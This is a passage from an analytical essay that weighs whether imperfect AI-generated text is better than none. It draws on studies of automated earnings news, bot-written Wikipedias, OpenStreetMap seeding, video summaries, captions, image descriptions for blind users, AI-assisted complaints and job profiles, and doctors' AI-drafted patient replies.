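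Fourie cites direct evidence that such a loss can happen. Bastani and colleagues gave almost a thousand secondary-school mathematics students ordinary GPT-4, a version that gave hints but withheld answers, or no AI. While students had access, their performance rose by 48% with the ordinary version and 127% with the hint version. After access ended, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% below students who had never had AI, while the hint version largely prevented the loss. The comparison group did the exercises without help, so the result concerns people who would otherwise have done the work. Mathematics exercises also differ from writing. More relevantly, an analysis of 56 school experiments found that writing about a subject improved learning by about 0.3 standard deviations, a modest gain.

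Biased AI suggestions might also harm people who would otherwise have written nothing, by shifting their opinions. In an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which Fourie also describes, 2,582 people wrote with or without an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of a public question. Those who saw the suggestions ended up about 0.4 points nearer the assistant's side on a five-point scale than those who wrote unaided, and warning them made no measurable difference. A person who never wrote about the question would not have seen the suggestions. But because the comparison was with people who wrote unaided, the size of the shift relative to not writing at all is unknown.

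Fourie's account also suggests that the availability of AI can make premise 1 true. Before AI, anyone who needed a manuscript had to start writing one. Now a person can get a plausible draft with no effort, and people tend to keep whatever they get by default. Across 58 studies of other kinds of choices, defaults moved behaviour by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Somebody who says "I wouldn't have written this without AI" may therefore be right about today, but might still have written it if AI had never existed. Fourie concedes that nobody has tested this part of the theory on scholars.

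Fourie's remedy is to write one's own account first and ask for help with the language afterwards. An author who does this has a rough text before the model starts, and an author who follows Wheeler's advice has a detailed outline. This is awkward for the "better than nothing" argument, because the habits that make machine prose more reliable also ensure that the author has something else to publish.

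### Gaps that nobody was filling

Sometimes the alternative really is no writing, and one well-studied case predates today's language models. In October 2014 the Associated Press, an American news agency, began to publish company earnings reports written by software. Its coverage grew from about 400 companies a quarter to more than 4,000. A typical article, about the snack maker Inventure Foods, gave the company's quarterly loss and revenue, analysts' forecasts and the change in its share price.

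Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu used the expansion as a natural experiment, a change made for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. AP added companies because software had made the articles cheap to produce, not because the companies' results had become more newsworthy. It added them in stages, so the researchers could compare companies with and without coverage in the same period. According to Simmons (2017), they studied 2,433 smaller companies with a median market value of $250 million and no previous AP earnings coverage. *I, Robot Journalist*, a later account from the Foster School of Business, gives the number as 2,268.

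After the articles began, trading in a company's shares rose by an average of 11% in the two days around its earnings announcement. Investors could also buy or sell more of the shares without moving the price. Prices did not become more volatile.

Even here, investors had an alternative to the articles, because the companies had already put the figures in press releases. Professional investors had acted on them hours before the articles appeared. Foster School of Business reports that the articles therefore had no effect on how well prices reflected a share's value. The researchers think the extra trading came from ordinary investors, who had not been following these companies. This is good evidence for a weaker version of premise 1: a text can have an effect even if every fact in it is public, as long as its readers would not have looked for the facts themselves.

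The study is less useful as a guide to today's AI prose. The AP software took figures from a vetted supplier and, in deHaan's words, "wraps some words around it", so it had little opportunity to invent anything. More trading also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, and the researchers could not see who read the articles or whether they made money.

A town council meeting that no reporter attends leaves a similar gap, and a language model can turn the recording into a news report. This is harder than reporting earnings, which arrive as numbers in fixed categories. A meeting is hours of speech, and the model has to work out who is talking, whether a motion passed and which of thirty items matters to residents. A report that attributes a vote to the wrong councillor could do real harm, and few readers would notice the error if no journalist was in the room. Without the AI report, residents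 would still have the recording and the official minutes, though the minutes may appear weeks later and few residents read them.

Researchers could test such reports much as Blankespoor, deHaan and Zhu tested the earnings stories. They would introduce the reports in some towns before others, compare each report with the approved minutes, and measure whether residents became better informed about decisions or more likely to attend meetings. Readership figures alone would not be enough, because a mistake does more harm when more people read it.

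### Whether a rough text attracts a better one or blocks it

Only the last of the four alternatives, a better human text later, raises the problem that the machine text might make the better one less likely. Unless that happens, the machine text does no harm here, because both texts can exist.

Suppose that the machine text is worth four minutes to a reader and a good human text ten. Let *p* be the chance that someone writes the good text if nobody publishes the machine version, and *q* the chance if somebody does. Leaving aside the readers who need something in the meantime, publishing is worthwhile when

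10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) > 10*p*

| Chance of a good text without the machine text (*p*) | Chance that must remain with it (*q*) |
|---|---|
| Below 40% | Any; publishing is always worthwhile |
| 50% | More than 17% |
| 60% | More than 33% |
| 80% | More than 67% |

The machine text is worth having if a good human text was unlikely, even if it rules that text out, but publishing it is a mistake if a good human text was likely and the machine text even moderately discourages someone from writing it. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that the decision depends on how likely the human text was and how much the machine text reduces that likelihood.

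Wikipedia has used programs to write articles several times. In 2002 a program called Rambot turned US census data into short articles about American towns, and it started the vast majority of the English edition's town, city and county articles. The English edition still thrived, but nobody knows how it would have covered small towns without those articles.

The largest attempt went worse. Sverker Johansson, a Swedish linguist, built Lsjbot, a program that fits facts from databases into a few hundred sentence templates. *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot* (Phiddian, 2025) describes how Lsjbot wrote millions of articles in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, mostly about species and places. Johansson, who is not fluent in Cebuano, wrote the templates with his wife, a native speaker. He hoped the articles would attract a "critical mass" of readers and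 editors, who would then write a richer encyclopaedia.

They did not come, which is partly why he retired the program. The Cebuano edition now has about 6.1 million articles and 245 active users, or roughly 25,000 articles for each. It gets tens of thousands of page views a month from the Philippines, while the English edition gets more than 100 million. Volunteers found grammatical and factual errors in many articles but were too few to correct them. The edition has had some unexpected uses. For instance, researchers have used it as a baseline to study how the English Wikipedia portrays Australia.

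This shows that millions of rough articles failed to attract better ones, but it doesn't show that they blocked any. Josh Lim, who edits other Philippine editions, told Phiddian that the country has a long colonial habit of undervaluing its native languages, which would keep readers away from a Cebuano encyclopaedia however it was produced. The Tagalog edition, which has far fewer articles and more human editing, gets about two million local page views a month. That is much more than the Cebuano edition gets, though Tagalog is also more widely spoken, and it is still a small fraction of the English edition's figure.

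Nagaraj's *Information Seeding and Knowledge Production in Online Communities* comes much closer to measuring the effect, though with a starting map instead of a starting text. It studies OpenStreetMap, a free world map drawn by volunteers. OpenStreetMap began its US coverage with data from the Census Bureau. Through an oversight, about 60% of counties received a complete census map and the rest received less complete versions. Since the volunteers had no part in the mistake, differences in what they did afterwards probably came from the starting map. The data cover more than 350 million contributions by over 577,000 people.

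Counties that started with the fuller map later received significantly fewer contributions and tended to have a lower-quality map in the long run. Having fewer gaps to fill could explain the drop in contributions, but it less easily explains the lower quality. Nagaraj argues that people look after what they feel they own, and that a finished map leaves newcomers nothing of their own to build. However, densely populated urban areas benefited from the fuller start, and it did not discourage the most committed volunteers. Ramm (2017), in *Scientific paper on "Information Seeding"*, shared the finding with OpenStreetMap's mailing list, where members had long argued about whether importing data helps start a local community or stunts it. He quoted the advice that managers might do better to hold back some existing information and let volunteers recreate it from scratch.

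The study is the best evidence that a ready-made start can block better work, but it does not quite test premise 1. Every county began with some map, so the study compares fuller starts with thinner ones, not with blank ones. It suggests that people are more likely to contribute when they can see gaps. If the same is true of text, which nobody has shown, a fluent machine article would discourage later writers more than a page of rough notes would, even if the article lacked substance, because it looks finished.

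In one case, a committee of the Wikimedia movement, which runs Wikipedia, decided that having no edition was better than keeping a poor one. On 12 September 2025 it accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives its reasons. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed over two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translation, first with experimental programs and later with tools such as Google Translate, had frequently produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The one active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to keep finding and deleting it. Eurac Research's *Greenland* adds that much of the content came from people who did not speak the language and so could not see the grammatical errors and meaningless words.

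Here premise 1 was close to true, since hardly any Greenlanders were writing articles. The machine text still failed because its errors were too frequent, its authors could not check it, and it misrepresented a small language to anyone who came across it, including companies collecting text to train new models. The decision is weaker evidence of blocking, because the edition had almost no community to drive away and the committee also cited the lack of contributors and an apparently negative attitude to the project in Greenland.

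The outcomes depend heavily on how many people can repair a text. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, but it still allowed them for translating articles from other editions. Such translation did much of the damage in Greenlandic, where only one expert could check the results. But even a large community has limits. Heather Ford, a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, told Phiddian that Wikipedia's choice of what to include is partly "a question of labour", and she fears that AI could make every edition too big to maintain.

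### When "better than nothing" becomes normal

A text can also make a better one less likely by changing what people expect. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, raised this worry about robot companions for lonely old people in *Alone Together* (2011). People first accept such a robot as better than no company, and Turkle warned that they then come to see it as normal and stop asking why nobody is there. Similarly, a town that adopts machine-written council reports because it has no reporter might later treat them as a reason not to pay for one.

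Showing this would require evidence that standards or provision fell after machine text arrived, and fell further than in similar places without it. Evidence that machine text is common, or that people have grown used to it, would not be enough. For councils, researchers could compare how many towns with and without AI reports hire a journalist over the following five years. For readers, they could ask people to rate the same set of reports before and after a year of reading machine-written ones.

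AP's software is famous for covering thousands of neglected companies, but it may also have taken over work that reporters were already doing. Simmons writes that the agency gave it the task of writing up quarterly earnings in general, which presumably included many of the 400 or so companies that AP had covered before. The reporters may have moved on to stories that needed them more.

The Philippine Wikipedias are a clearer example of standards falling and then recovering. Lim believes the flood of bot-written articles set off a "race to the bottom", in which editors of neighbouring editions began to value the number of articles over their quality. The Tagalog edition grew to about 80,000 articles during this race. Lim and other editors have since deleted many of the short ones because they were too much work to maintain, and the edition is now about half that size.

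## Summaries of videos and other recordings

Recordings are one of the best examples of imperfect text being better than none, because most videos have no written version and nobody is likely to write one. Reading is also faster than listening. An hour-long lecture at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words. At a common reading speed of 240 words a minute, the transcript takes a little under forty minutes to read, and a 500-word summary takes about two. For a deaf viewer, text may be the only way to learn what the lecturer said.

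A hearing person can also watch the video, so how accurate a summary needs to be depends on whether people use it to choose what to watch or as a substitute for watching.

### How software turns a recording into a summary

Usually a speech recognition program transcribes the recording, and a language model then summarizes the transcript. Some newer models accept sound and images directly. Hoeben-Kuil, van Dijck and colleagues (2025) tested one of these, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* The model receives the soundtrack and one still image per second of video.

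Suppose a Dr Nguyen says in a recorded lecture that a drug may have slowed a disease in patients under fifty in one small trial. A slide shows that the drug did nothing for older patients, and someone in the audience objects that the trial was too short. Each stage of summarising the recording can introduce a different kind of error.

Speech recognition matches sounds to likely words, so it does worst on unusual ones. It may turn "Nguyen" into "win", or one drug's name into a similar one. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, found this fault in automatic captions for live television, especially with names that are uncommon in English. The captions also often lacked speaker labels. If someone raises an objection during Nguyen's lecture, a transcript without labels runs it into the lecture, and a summary may then present it as Nguyen's own view. *DIAL-SUMMER*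 (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in summaries of conversations, treats such misattribution as a kind of hallucination, the usual term for content a model invents. It also counts putting remarks in the wrong order or changing their meaning as hallucination.

A model that receives only the transcript has no access to the slide, so its summary omits the older patients unless Nguyen mentions them aloud. Adding images sampled from the video helps with a slide that stays up for a minute, but much less with fast events. At one image per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 14 metres between images, and the model's account of what happened in between is a guess.

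The last stage discards about 95% of the words. Qualifiers such as "may have" and "in one small trial" are easy to lose because the sentence still makes sense without them, which leaves "The drug slows the disease." The model may also add a plausible claim that nobody made, such as that doctors already prescribe the drug.

A language model can sometimes correct a transcription error by guessing the misheard word from its context. It can also hide an error by rewriting a garbled phrase as a clean sentence, which removes the sign that something went wrong.

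### How often the summaries are wrong

Hoeben-Kuil and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarize 120 YouTube clips in two or three sentences each. The clips showed housing defects, traffic accidents, damaged property and faulty products. Two annotators compared each summary with its clip and found false details in 45% of the summaries and missing events in 36%. Many of these errors were minor, but the annotators rated 28.3% of the summaries as low quality, meaning that omissions or invented details badly misrepresented the event.

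Summaries of traffic clips were by far the worst. The model invented sequences of events and confused left with right. It did better on clips with a voice-over, though it sometimes followed the narration when the pictures contradicted it. A lecture is mostly speech, so its summary would probably contain fewer errors than one of silent dashcam footage. The figures are approximate because the annotators, who were among the paper's authors, often disagreed about quality and completeness.

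Comparable figures for meetings are scarce, but researchers have tested AI versions of the news on a large scale. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, organised one test for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers to news questions from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy. The assistants did much better on simple facts, such as how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, than on fast-moving stories.

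Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable result in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They collected 41,331 news article summaries generated by the tools built into three web browsers. In an average summary, the source article supported 82.8% of the sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither confirmed nor contradicted the remaining 14.7%. Microsoft's Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, and Google's Chrome did worst, with 76.6%. A language model scored the summaries, and the researchers checked its scoring against human judgements.

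The two tests measured different tasks. The assistants had to find their own sources, while the browsers were given the article, just as a model summarising a lecture from a good transcript is given its source. The tests also counted errors differently. The summaries that Xia and colleagues examined by hand had about ten sentences each, so a rate of 2.5% per sentence means roughly one contradicted sentence for every four summaries. Most of the faults were imprecise wording or added background, and few were outright inventions.

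Imprecise wording can matter a great deal when it drops a hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, published in April 2025, examined nearly 5,000 AI summaries of scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B stated conclusions more broadly than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human-written ones. Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the chance of an overgeneralisation compared with asking for a simple summary, according to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*.

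Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what the summary is for. The objection is fair when someone wants to know whether Nguyen's lecture covers their disease, because "The drug slows the disease" is enough to answer that. It doesn't excuse the sentence if a 70-year-old patient reads it and asks for the drug.

The evidence on whether newer models do better is mixed. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. But when the BBC repeated its earlier test of news answers, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. The assistants also refused fewer questions, with the rate falling from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% in the international one.

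A model's size may matter as much as its age. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on 75 questions about cancer research papers. It found no inventions or distortions in the answers of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two in those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and seven in those of GPT-5 Nano. Answering a specific question is easier than deciding what matters in an hour of speech, so this does not show that large models summarise without error. But Flash also did poorly on the YouTube clips, and a larger model might have done better. The best models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and probably make fewer mistakes, though people who rely on free or built-in tools may not be using them.

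### Deciding whether to watch, or not watching

A summary that helps someone decide whether to watch can contain more errors, because watching the recording will correct them. The break-even formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the ordinary summary from before, which takes two minutes to read and is worth ten if correct, misleads readers 28.3% of the time, the rate at which Hoeben-Kuil and colleagues found low-quality summaries.

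If people read a summary instead of watching the video, a mistake in it might waste thirty minutes of their time. If they use the summary to choose a video, a mistake might waste the five minutes it takes to notice that the video is not what they expected.

| Use of the summary | Harm of a mistake | Break-even error rate | Average result at 28.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instead of watching | 30 minutes | (10 − 2) / (10 + 30) = 20% | Loses 3.3 minutes |
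| To decide whether to watch | 5 minutes | (10 − 2) / (10 + 5) = 53% | Gains 3.8 minutes |

The same summary is therefore harmful in one use and helpful in the other. The first result depends heavily on the error rate, which assumes that every low-quality summary misleads its reader and that nobody notices. The browser summaries look better. If a quarter of them contain a contradicted sentence and half of those sentences matter, 12.5% mislead, and someone who reads one instead of the source gains three minutes on average. The second result doesn't count the loss to people who skip a good lecture because the summary made it sound dull, and who never find out that it was good.

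Direct evidence that summaries help people choose is weak. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), 30 people used an academic search engine with and without AI summaries of the results. They rated the version with summaries slightly better, but the differences could have been due to chance. They also rarely opened the full summaries.

Further evidence suggests that people use AI instead of the source. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 917 people answered questions about news and history from YouTube clips of up to five minutes. Some had only the videos, while others could also question an AI assistant that had processed them.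 Without the assistant, people watched the relevant passage for 75% of the questions. With it, they relied on the assistant alone for 42% and watched without asking it for only about 26%.

People who had an AI assistant and skipped the relevant passage lost little accuracy as long as the assistant was right. On the longer clips, they answered about 85% of questions correctly, compared with 86% for people who watched the passage without AI and about 50% for people who skipped it and had no assistant. AI help also saved time, around 25% on the longer clips.

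In the last round, the researchers made the assistant give some participants plausible false answers. Among these participants, accuracy fell to around 20% for those who did not watch the passage, well below the score of people with neither video nor AI, but their confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5. Some people did become suspicious, and the share who checked the video after asking the assistant rose from 8% to 16% on short clips and from 10% to 14% on longer ones.

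The false answers were planted, so the experiment shows the effect of errors but not how often they occur. Together, the figures for longer clips imply that people who don't watch would score better without the assistant only if it were wrong more than half the time. This is strong evidence that the assistant is better than nothing in a quiz, where a wrong answer is penalized no more than a blank one, but in real life a false belief can be much worse than not knowing. Participants also chose whether to watch, so those who skipped the video may have differed from those who didn't.

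### Summaries that companies withdrew

In December 2024 an iPhone feature that condensed news notifications falsely told some readers that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The alert appeared under the BBC's name, and the BBC complained. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that Apple first promised to make the role of AI clearer, then suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps in January 2025. Willison mentions another alert, "Netanyahu arrested", which the feature had made from a headline about an arrest warrant. He understands that the summaries came from a small model running on the phone.

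Apple could not have defended these alerts as better than nothing, because a journalist had already written a short, accurate headline for each story. The feature saved readers a few seconds but hid those headlines. It also harmed the news organisations. In a BBC survey of British adults, 42% said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

In November 2025, Amazon introduced AI-made video recaps of earlier seasons for some Prime Video series. It had pulled them by 12 December, according to *Prime Video Pulls AI Show Recaps After Fans Spot Fallout Errors* (Alston, 2025). The *Fallout* recap placed flashbacks in the 1950s, although they take place in 2077. It also had one character offer another the choice to "die or join him", which gets a key detail of the final episode wrong, according to the technology news site Thurrott.

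The harm to any one viewer was trivial, but a popular series has many viewers, and plenty of them know the plot. An employee who had seen the season could have caught both mistakes in the time it takes to watch the recap, and even a small improvement for each viewer would have justified the work. Nobody can check summaries of a million obscure lectures this way, but those lectures have no other summaries.

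### Captions when the alternative is silence

Automatic captions are a stricter test of the claim. Without them, a deaf person watching a video that nobody has captioned would have no captions at all, yet many deaf viewers strongly criticise them. One reason is that American broadcasters have increasingly used speech recognition to replace the trained people who captioned live television, which led to many complaints.

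Thompson and colleagues, nearly all of whom are deaf or hard of hearing, showed 216 regular caption users short clips from live television. The clips had either the original broadcast captions, most of them probably made by people, or automatic captions from a company that supplies broadcasters. Participants saw each kind both in time with the speech and with a delay, typically 7 to 12 seconds for the broadcast captions, as on air, and about two seconds for the automatic ones. They rated the captions' quality and their own understanding from 1 to 7.

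| Captions | Quality, in time | Quality, delayed | Understanding, in time | Understanding, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | 5.09 | 3.66 | 5.65 | 4.74 |
| Automatic | 5.20 | 4.81 | 5.70 | 5.49 |

Viewers therefore found the automatic captions about as good as the broadcast ones when both were in sync with the speech, and clearly better with realistic delays. But only 4 of the 70 automatic transcripts and 11 of the 70 broadcast ones reached 98 points out of 100, the threshold for good captions on a professional scale that weighs each error by its seriousness. About half of the participants said live captions in general frustrated them.

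Delay annoyed many of them more than mistakes did. One wrote, "I would rather have incomplete captions in sync with the spoken words". Live captions, like the long security reports at curl, are an exception to the rule that errors matter more than awkward presentation. A viewer can often work out the correct word from the picture and the rest of the sentence, but captions that arrive ten seconds late no longer match the picture.

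The ratings may still overstate how well people understood the automatic captions, because people can rate only how well they think they understood. If a wrong word fits the sentence, viewers may not notice it and so won't lower their rating. Viewers' ratings followed the measured error rates much less closely for automatic captions than for broadcast ones, and unnoticed errors might explain this. The automatic captions also varied less on two of the study's three accuracy measures, which by itself weakens such a correlation, but they varied slightly more on the professional scale.

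### Image descriptions that blind users cannot check

Blind people use AI models to describe photographs, screens, clothes and packaging. Sighted volunteers can do this too, but they are slower and not always available. Users generally like the AI descriptions. In a diary study in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025), blind and low-vision participants rated their satisfaction with the information at 4.15 out of 5 on average, and their trust in it at 3.75.

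Blind and low-vision people know that AI descriptions can be wrong, but have difficulty telling which ones are. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, asked 15 blind or low-vision people to point out unreliable claims in AI descriptions of nine images chosen for their difficulty. Given a single description, participants flagged an average of 0.53 claims per image, even though they were looking for faults. They rated the descriptions' reliability at 5.78 out of 7.

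For other images, participants received a digest of nine descriptions from three models, which showed where the models agreed and disagreed. With the digest, they flagged 2.62 claims per image and rated the descriptions' reliability lower, at 3.93. The extra suspicion was mostly justified. They rightly identified 91 incorrect or speculative claims, up from 18, while false alarms rose from 5 to 13.

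When participants had only one description, they had to judge it by its style. More than half of their objections were about a lack of detail, and wording such as "appears to be" also made them suspicious. One participant found a description very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", although it was among those with the most factual errors. So when a model leaves out hedges, blind readers lose one of their few clues to a description's reliability.

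Readers can also spot errors using their own knowledge. A participant interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught a wrong measurement only because they already knew the subject. Without such knowledge, people may blame themselves. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) describes users who attributed minor errors to their own camera angle or lighting when the model may have caused them. Users who do this often will keep trusting the model more than they should.

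An AI description of a friend's holiday photograph that gets the colour of a boat wrong is still far more useful to a blind person than no description. Errors matter more on a medicine label, where a model can misread "6mg" as "8mg" and the user could instead ask someone else or wait. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind participants checked text read by an AI less often than other kinds of output, but for medication labels and medical reports they wanted a sighted person to confirm it or several AI tools to agree. Comparing tools exposes a mistake only when their answers differ, and a mistake that they all make looks like confirmation.

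## Letters, emails and personal messages

People write letters to share information, to ask for something, and to show the recipient that they made an effort. A model can help with the first two, but if the sender makes no effort, the letter won't be evidence of any, even if it is well written.

How much the writer's effort matters depends on the letter. A complaint to a bank succeeds if the facts and the request are clear, whether or not the customer struggled with the wording. A condolence note tells the recipient almost nothing new and asks for nothing, so most of its value comes from the effort of writing it. A job enquiry, a doctor's reply and an apology fall in between, roughly in increasing order of how much the effort matters.

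### Complaints to a company

Many bank customers, like the tenant writing to the landlord, need a model's help to write. Americans in dispute with a financial company can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a government agency. The bureau records whether the company gave the customer any relief, such as a refund. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) ran 1.13 million of these complaints through an AI detector for *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*. The share that scored at least 99% for AI use rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8% in March 2024. It rose first in areas where many residents speak a language other than English at home.

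Companies gave relief in 49.3% of the complaints probably written with AI and 39.9% of those probably written without it. The people who used AI may have had different disputes, so the researchers also estimated the effect from local differences in internet access and home language, measured before ChatGPT existed. Both predicted who would use AI, but before ChatGPT neither had a detectable link to who got relief. By this estimate, using AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. The estimate assumes that the two local differences affect relief only through AI use, which the earlier data support but cannot prove. It also suggests that people who used AI would otherwise have done worse than similar customers.

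Three experiments tested whether the wording alone could have this effect. ChatGPT edited 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. People acting as complaint handlers rated how likely they were to offer money, from 1 to 7. The edited versions scored about 0.3 points higher, both with ordinary participants and with people who had worked in finance. In the third experiment, which used new complaints and kept the two versions equally long, the gain was 0.17. In a pilot study, complaints that had really won money scored about half a point higher than those that had not, so the gains from editing were roughly a third to three-fifths of that difference.

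The extra relief is a clear gain for the customer but a cost to the company. It is an overall improvement only if it goes to people who deserve it, which the study cannot show. Some people probably used to lose good cases because their complaints were badly written. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators check whether companies treat complaints with the same facts alike.

None of these figures covers people who would have stayed silent without AI. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot identify from their records the customers whom AI drew into complaining, and the experiments compared edited complaints with rough ones. Someone who doesn't complain has no chance of relief through this channel, so they gain the complaint's whole chance of success if AI leads them to file one. Even if such people had weak cases and won only one time in ten, they would gain 10 percentage points, more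 than the 6.9 that AI adds for people who would have complained anyway. This is a strong case for the individual, but it leaves out the effect of many new complaints on the office that has to read them. It also assumes that the model keeps the facts accurate, as the researchers ensured it did.

### Job applications in a second language

An employer may care about the effort put into an application as well as its contents, because careful writing might be a sign of a careful worker. If so, a tool that improves the writing hides information the employer wanted. But if employers prefer well-written applications only because they are easier to understand, help with writing benefits both applicant and employer.

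van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, tested the two explanations on an online job market in 2021. The site offered half of 480,948 new jobseekers a tool that underlined errors in their profiles and suggested corrections. Among those whose profiles the site approved, people with the tool were 8% more likely to find work within a month. The starting point was low, at about 3%, so this amounts to one extra person hired for every 400 or so.

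After each job, employers privately rated the worker out of ten. The average was 8.84 in both groups, which suggests that the tool had not disguised poor workers as good ones. The researchers calculated that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting extra hires who were as little as 0.2 standard deviations worse, which is a small difference. The result supports the view that better writing helps employers see what an applicant can do.

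More than four-fifths of the jobseekers lived in countries where English is not the native language. The tool improved their spelling more than native speakers' spelling, and nearly all of the improvement was among the weaker half of spellers. However, the increase in hiring was no larger for people from non-English-speaking countries. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that help improves weak writers' applications than that weak writers gain the most jobs from it. It also can't show how many of the extra hires took work from other applicants.

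The tool corrected what people had already written, so the alternative was a rougher profile. About 46% of people submitted a profile whether or not they had the tool. A chatbot that writes the first draft might help some of the others finish, which a spelling checker is unlikely to do. But the chatbot could also list skills the applicant lacks, which might well disappoint employers.

### Doctors' replies to patients

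A patient who writes to a doctor needs a correct answer and wants some sign that the doctor has paid attention. Without an AI draft, the doctor would usually still reply, though perhaps later or in fewer words. The case for AI drafting is therefore that it saves time or improves the reply.

In 2023 several American hospitals began testing drafting software in their medical record systems. The software drafts a reply from the patient's message and part of the record, and the doctor, nurse or pharmacist can edit the draft or start from a blank page. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 staff at Stanford for five weeks. On average, staff used 20% of the available drafts, and the time they spent on messages did not change significantly.

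Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, made a better comparison, between 52 San Diego doctors who received drafts at staggered dates and 70 colleagues who received none. Doctors with drafts spent 21.8% longer reading before they began to reply, because they had two texts to read. Their writing time did not fall significantly, and their replies grew 17.9% longer. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, found that staff at a Dutch hospital started from the draft in 58% of cases and wrote faster when they kept most of it, but they too spent longer reading, which used up the time they saved.

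One of the San Diego doctors' replies shows why the drafts needed work. A patient wrote that their knee had recovered but their elbow hurt. The 103-word draft was polite and suggested that an X-ray or physiotherapy might be necessary. The doctor kept its first sentence, about the knee, and replaced the rest. The final 59-word reply explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury and that an examination should come first. A patient would have found nothing wrong with the draft, but it lacked the medical judgement they were seeking.

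Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, looked for this fault on a larger scale. They compared the content of clinicians' replies with the content of replies that three small language models wrote without special instructions.

| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
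| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment or tests | 19% | 82% |

Clinicians often asked for more information, while the models went straight to an assessment and a plan. Instructions can partly correct this. When the researchers told the models what a good reply may contain, 26% of drafts asked about symptoms, but 94% still gave an assessment.

Larger commercial models did only slightly better. A clinician who started from the best model's draft would keep about a fifth of it and still have to add more than half of what they wanted to say. Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that this would save about a quarter of the editing. But starting from another clinician's reply would save only 24%, so a poor match does not mean that a draft is bad. Doctors answer the same message differently, and a model cannot predict which answer a particular doctor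 would give.

*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Dartmouth's own account of the research, warns that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. The study counted edits but didn't measure time, so the hospital timings are better evidence on this point, and they mostly show no overall change in time spent. The hospital tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models probably write better drafts, but doctors still have to read them.

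Staff seem to value the drafts for other reasons. At Stanford, their average score for the mental load of dealing with messages fell from 61 to 47 out of 100. Fewer than half of the participants completed both surveys and there was no comparison group, so enthusiasm for a new tool may explain part of the fall. Still, even a poor draft can make it easier to start a reply, which matters to someone with many messages to answer.

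*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes software at another hospital system, in New York, that drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% to which staff sent no reply. The drafts for those unanswered messages didn't help patients, because a draft reaches them only after a member of staff approves it, and they gave staff more to look through. Many of the messages may not have needed an answer.

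### Mistakes that doctors miss

Doctors can miss errors when they review AI-drafted replies to patients. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any changes, the medical reference service epocrates reports.

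This experiment was small and used planted errors, but it shows that an expert reader can be a weak safeguard. If doctors miss two-thirds of serious errors, one such error in every 50 drafts would leave serious errors in about 1.3% of replies, which is the break-even rate for medical advice. The harm is also easier to avoid here than in a lecture summary, because the doctor could have written the reply without the draft.

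### Patients who feel cared for

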